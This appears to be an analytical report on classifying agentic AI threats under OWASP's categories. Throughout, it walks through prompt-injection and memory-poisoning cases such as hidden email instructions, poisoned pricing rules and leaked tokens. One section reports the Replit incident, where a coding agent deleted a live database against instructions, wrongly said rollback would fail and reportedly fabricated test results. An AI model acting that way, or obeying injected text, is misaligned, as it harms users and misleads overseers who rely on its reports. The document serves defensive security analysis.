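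On a test set of 42 attacks and 260 harmless tasks modeled on the company's data, the system found 67% of the attacks and raised no false alarms, while some competing detectors raised up to 40. Li and colleagues favored precision because each false alarm leads to an expensive investigation. On AgentDojo, their system found every attack and raised three false alarms in 93 tasks, so AgentDojo's attacks may be easier to spot than those a company would face. Uber added a separate tool to block leaked passwords and keys immediately. The main sensor, however, collects its data once an hour, so it could help a company cancel a 500-seat booking but not prevent one.

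## Telling tool misuse from memory poisoning, privilege compromise and accidents

Version 1.1 of the guide groups defenses by threat. Playbook 2 covers Memory Poisoning (T1), Playbook 3 covers Tool Misuse (T2) and Privilege Compromise (T3), and Playbook 4 also covers T3. A security team investigating an agent's fraudulent bookings may therefore miss a whole set of defenses if it overlooks one of the threats involved.

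### What T1 and T3 cover

In Memory Poisoning, an attacker puts malicious or false data into an agent's memory, which can change the agent's decisions and lead to unauthorized operations. OWASP includes both short-term and long-term memory. An attacker can use direct prompt injection to poison their own memory if the agent keeps a separate one for each user, and one user can affect the rest if they share a memory. In one example, an attacker plants incorrect refund policies in a customer service system that other agents then rely on.

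In Privilege Compromise, an attacker exploits weaknesses in permission management to perform unauthorized actions. These include badly managed roles, overly permissive settings, and permissions that an agent inherits automatically. For example, if nothing enforces the limits of each role, an attacker might use an agent that works across several company systems to get from HR data to finance data. An attacker might also create a rogue agent that inherits legitimate credentials.

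These definitions describe different aspects of an attack: what the attacker corrupted (T1), what the attacker got the agent to do (T2), and which permission control failed (T3). One attack can therefore have all three labels. OWASP doesn't explain its list this way, but its examples fit this reading better than one that allows each attack only one label.

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reach a similar view from a review of 66 studies. They classify each threat by the part of the system it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates, and the kinds of agent on which researchers have tested it. A threat can have several labels under each heading. In one example, a malicious document distorts an agent's reasoning, persists in its memory and eventually triggers an unauthorized action, so a single label would leave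 out most of what happened. But their scheme doesn't record the order of events, so an incident report would still need a timeline.

### The border with memory poisoning

In OWASP's first example of memory poisoning (T1), an attacker keeps reinforcing a false pricing rule until an AI travel agent's memory records chartered flights as free. The agent then makes unauthorized bookings that bypass payment checks. The attack corrupts the memory, but the loss comes from misuse of the booking tool, which is T2. The two T2 scenarios that begin with a poisoned memory or vector database overlap with T1 in the same way.

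Persistence across sessions doesn't separate the two threats, because the guide lists cross-session attacks under T2 and attacks on short-term memory under T1. When the travel assistant reads the email with the hidden line, that line enters the text the model is working from, which is part of its short-term memory. Taken literally, T1 would therefore cover every indirect prompt injection, and a security team would learn very little from the label.

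Kumar and colleagues use a narrower rule in the Agent Incident Registry, their catalog of public incidents. They apply Memory and Context Poisoning, the closest category in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, when corrupted content that the agent has stored or can retrieve affects its later reasoning, planning or tool use. The false pricing rule qualifies, but the hidden line does not if the assistant reads the email once and keeps nothing from it. EchoLeak is harder to classify because the attacker's email sat in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, but nobody had changed anything that Copilot itself had stored.

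The persistence of a false rule in memory matters more for the cleanup than for classifying the attack. If the travel company notices the free charters and only blocks the agent from booking more, the false rule stays in memory and the agent may keep quoting customers a price of zero. If the company only restores the memory, the booking tool will still accept a price of zero the next time somebody plants one. The company therefore needs to repair both the memory and the booking tool. For the memory, Playbook 2 recommends recording the source of each update and keeping snapshots so that the company can return to an earlier state. For the booking tool, checking the price against the charter operator's own list would be a form of the pre-execution validation that OWASP recommends for T2.

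Some memory attacks involve no tool misuse. In another T1 example, an attacker gradually alters a security system's memory until the system classifies malicious activity as normal. The harm is that the system then fails to raise an alarm. In a third example, the attacker spreads requests over several sessions so that the agent, with its limited memory, never recognizes them as an attempt to gain administrator access. The attack succeeds because the agent forgets, and the attacker may not have planted anything false. It ends in unauthorized administrator access, so T3 describes the result better than T1 does.

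### The border with privilege compromise

In tool misuse (T2), the agent stays within its granted permissions, while privilege compromise (T3) involves a failure in managing permissions. Both can apply when the permissions themselves are wrong. As a rule of thumb, T3 applies if a correctly configured permission check could have blocked the action without information about what the user wanted, whether or not T2 also applies.

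Both can apply to a confused deputy, OWASP's term for an agent that has higher privileges than its user and is tricked into performing unauthorized actions on the user's behalf. Suppose an employee may see only their own salary, but the HR agent's database account can read everyone's. The employee claims to be preparing a payroll report and asks for the whole table. The agent stays within its own permissions when it answers, but the employee gets data they have no right to see.

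This is T2 because the employee deceived the agent into misusing a database tool, and also T3 because the system never checked the employee's rights. OWASP recommends limiting what an agent can do on a user's behalf and checking that the person who submits a prompt is authorized for the action. With those checks, the system would refuse to show the employee other people's salaries, however convincing the story.

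The attack that emails out the passport scan is tool misuse (T2) without privilege compromise (T3). The user is allowed to email the scan, and the travel assistant acts with the user's authority, so the same permission checks would let the message through.

Sotiropoulos gives a more complicated case of the confused deputy under ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse. A coding assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a service that stores software projects. The assistant leaks the token to a lower-privileged coordinating agent while handing over a task. An attacker sends that agent a request, and it uses the token to delete a private project or make it public. The agent's credentials allow this, so the case could count as T2, but nobody meant the agent to have the token. T3 describes the cause better, and a token that works only for the original task would prevent the attack.

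Timing can also determine whether an attack is T2 or T3. In an OWASP example of T3, an attacker gets an agent to take on temporary administrator rights, then keeps them to extract sensitive data. Suppose the agent may request these rights for up to 15 minutes. If the attacker gets it to export the data after ten minutes, the agent is still within its granted permissions, so the export is T2. If the same deception gets it to export the same data after 40 minutes, the export succeeds only because the rights failed to expire, so T3 applies.

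OWASP's discussion also mixes tool misuse with privilege compromise. Its T2 entry presents tool chaining as a distinctive feature of tool misuse, but the guide's main explanation of chaining is in a passage on privilege compromise. Baek and colleagues also discuss chaining under privilege escalation, noting that "individually permitted operations may compose into an unauthorized trajectory", and they put tool abuse and unauthorized actions in the same family of threats. Chaining is a borderline case because each permission check can work correctly while the overall policy fails. That counts as a failure of permission management if the owner could reasonably have written a rule for the whole sequence.

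The table applies these distinctions to examples from the guide's three model systems.

| Example | Label in the guide | Does another label fit? |
|---|---|---|
| False sensor readings teach a smart-home agent to treat break-ins as normal | T1 | No, because the agent only fails to react |
| Repeated, slightly altered false claims teach an expense agent to approve fraud | T1 | T2, because the agent approves payments within its permissions |
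| A workplace assistant sends private data out in a calendar invite | T2 | Not T3, because the user may read the data and send invites |
| An expense agent exports customer records | T2 | T3, if the agent had no need for that access |
| An attacker tricks a smart-home agent into activating emergency access | T3 | T2, if the agent had permission to activate it |
| An expense agent gets an administrator role through a weak role check | T3 | Not T2, because the agent exceeds its permissions |

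### Changed goals and misaligned agents

Tool misuse also overlaps with Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation (T6), since both entries include agent hijacking. In an OWASP example of T6 involving the workplace assistant, a user asks for an email summary, but instructions hidden in the emails make the assistant chain its tools and send data out. This is almost the same attack as the calendar example under T2. In T6, the attacker also replaces the agent's goal, which doesn't happen in all tool misuse. For example, when a manipulated input makes a booking agent reserve 500 seats, the agent is still trying to book a trip for its customer.

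Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors (T7) can overlap with tool misuse. The threat table says that T7 arises "without direct malicious input", which should make it easier to separate, but the longer description includes attackers who exploit prompt injection, and two of the three model systems have a T7 example with an attacker. In one of them, an injected instruction makes the workplace assistant email data to an attacker while giving the user a good summary. The email is tool misuse, and the summary hides it. In the smart-home example, which fits the table better, the agent approves suspicious access requests because it puts the user's convenience ahead of security.

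### The Replit deletion

An incident in July 2025 raises the question of whether tool misuse requires an attacker. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system, and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, the agent also reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results.

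Most of these details come from Lemkin's social media posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. The cause is less certain. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked after the database returned empty results. This reply is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its actions whether or not the explanation is true.

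The deletion meets three of T2's five conditions. The agent used a tool it was allowed to use, its credentials permitted the deletion despite the freeze, and the deletion did harm. But Fortune reports no attacker and no deception of the agent, so the incident isn't T2.

Version 1.1 of the guide lists the incident as a supply chain attack, which is hard to justify because there is no sign that anyone tampered with the agent's components. In its own explanation, OWASP mentions poor separation between test and production systems, unsandboxed tools, and prompts that the agent carried out without validation. These are design weaknesses that would be just as dangerous if every component were genuine.

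T7 fits better because it allows for harm without malicious input, but the fit is imperfect. The threat table distinguishes T7 from hallucination, in which a model generates false information, and OWASP says the Replit agent hallucinated a fake database before deleting the real one. If that account is right, the incident also falls partly outside T7. The guide's entry for Cascading Hallucination Attacks (T5) is about false information spreading through a system, usually with an attacker's help. An isolated accident caused by a model's mistake has no obvious place in the list.

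Sotiropoulos and colleagues put the incident under Rogue Agents (ASI10) in their announcement of the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The incident could also fit ASI02, which doesn't require an attacker.

The absence of an attacker in Lemkin's case matters more for classifying the incident than for preventing similar ones. Masad said that Replit had introduced automatic separation between development and production databases and improved its rollback systems, and that it was working on a planning-only mode for the agent. Separate databases would also limit the damage if an attacker tricked the agent into deleting everything. A filter for malicious instructions would not have helped in Lemkin's case, because there were none.

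### Overlap and accidents in the incident record

Records in the Agent Incident Registry often fall into more than one category. Kumar and colleagues consider 451 of its 487 records to be within the scope of OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications. They assigned these records an average of 2.14 category codes each, and gave 350 of them (78%) more than one.

Part of this overlap comes from the coding method. The researchers kept the codes a curator had already assigned and added any others that their written rules supported. For 175 records, the codes come only from the rules. A second reviewer checked the whole catalog but could see the existing labels, so the registry has no independent measure of agreement between coders. Still, a single category probably rarely covers everything of interest in an incident.

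The registry classifies incidents by ASI category, not T-number, so it can't be used to count T2 incidents. To be classified as ASI02, an incident must involve an agent using a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within its privileges. Both the passport attack and the Replit deletion would meet that requirement, but only the passport attack is T2.

The registry also contains 92 failures with no adversary, 87 of which caused real harm. Some of these involve physical systems that don't use generative AI. But 38 of the failures, 34 of them harmful, involve generative systems in which the agent itself acted, so Replit was not an isolated case.

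Neither figure is a failure rate, because the registry doesn't record how many agents ran without trouble, and harmless accidents are less likely to become public. The share of incidents with real harm also depends heavily on how they come to light. Only two of the 199 records from responsible disclosure, where researchers typically report a weakness to the vendor, involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

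Accidents need separate tests because many existing tests assume an attacker. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 cases in the InjecAgent test suite place a malicious instruction in a tool's response. An agent could pass all of them and still delete a database by accident. To test for that, a developer would have to vary the agent's workload, permissions and starting conditions without adding malicious content.

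### Cisco's criticism of the OWASP lists

Broad categories can lack detail as well as overlap. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, argue that OWASP's two Top 10 lists lack "granularity on attack manifestation", meaning detail about the forms that attacks take, and are difficult to turn into specific security controls. Their criticism does not cover the guide, and they make it while presenting Cisco's own alternative.

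The point about detail also applies to T2. Cisco's framework has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It divides tool exploitation into parameter manipulation, tool poisoning, unsafe execution through a system, browser or file, and tool shadowing. A tester using it could record the 500-seat booking and the malicious shell command under different headings, while the guide puts both under T2. The complaint about controls applies less to the guide, because its playbooks list defenses for each group of threats.

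Categories also overlap in Cisco's more detailed framework. The passport attack would count both as indirect prompt injection, which the framework places under goal hijacking, and as data exfiltration through agent tools, which it places under privacy violations. Chang and colleagues accept that one technique can serve several objectives. They also credit OWASP's lists with turning scattered research into testable categories that help teams with threat modeling.

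Overlapping labels do little harm in that kind of work. If a team lists the false charter price under both T1 and T2, the worst result is some duplicated effort, and the team is more likely to repair both the memory and the booking tool. Overlap causes more trouble when somebody counts incidents. A company that reports 12 cases of T2 and 9 of T1 could have had anywhere from 12 to 21 incidents. Kumar and colleagues record the dominant category first and the others after it, so counting only the first categories gives the number of incidents in scope.
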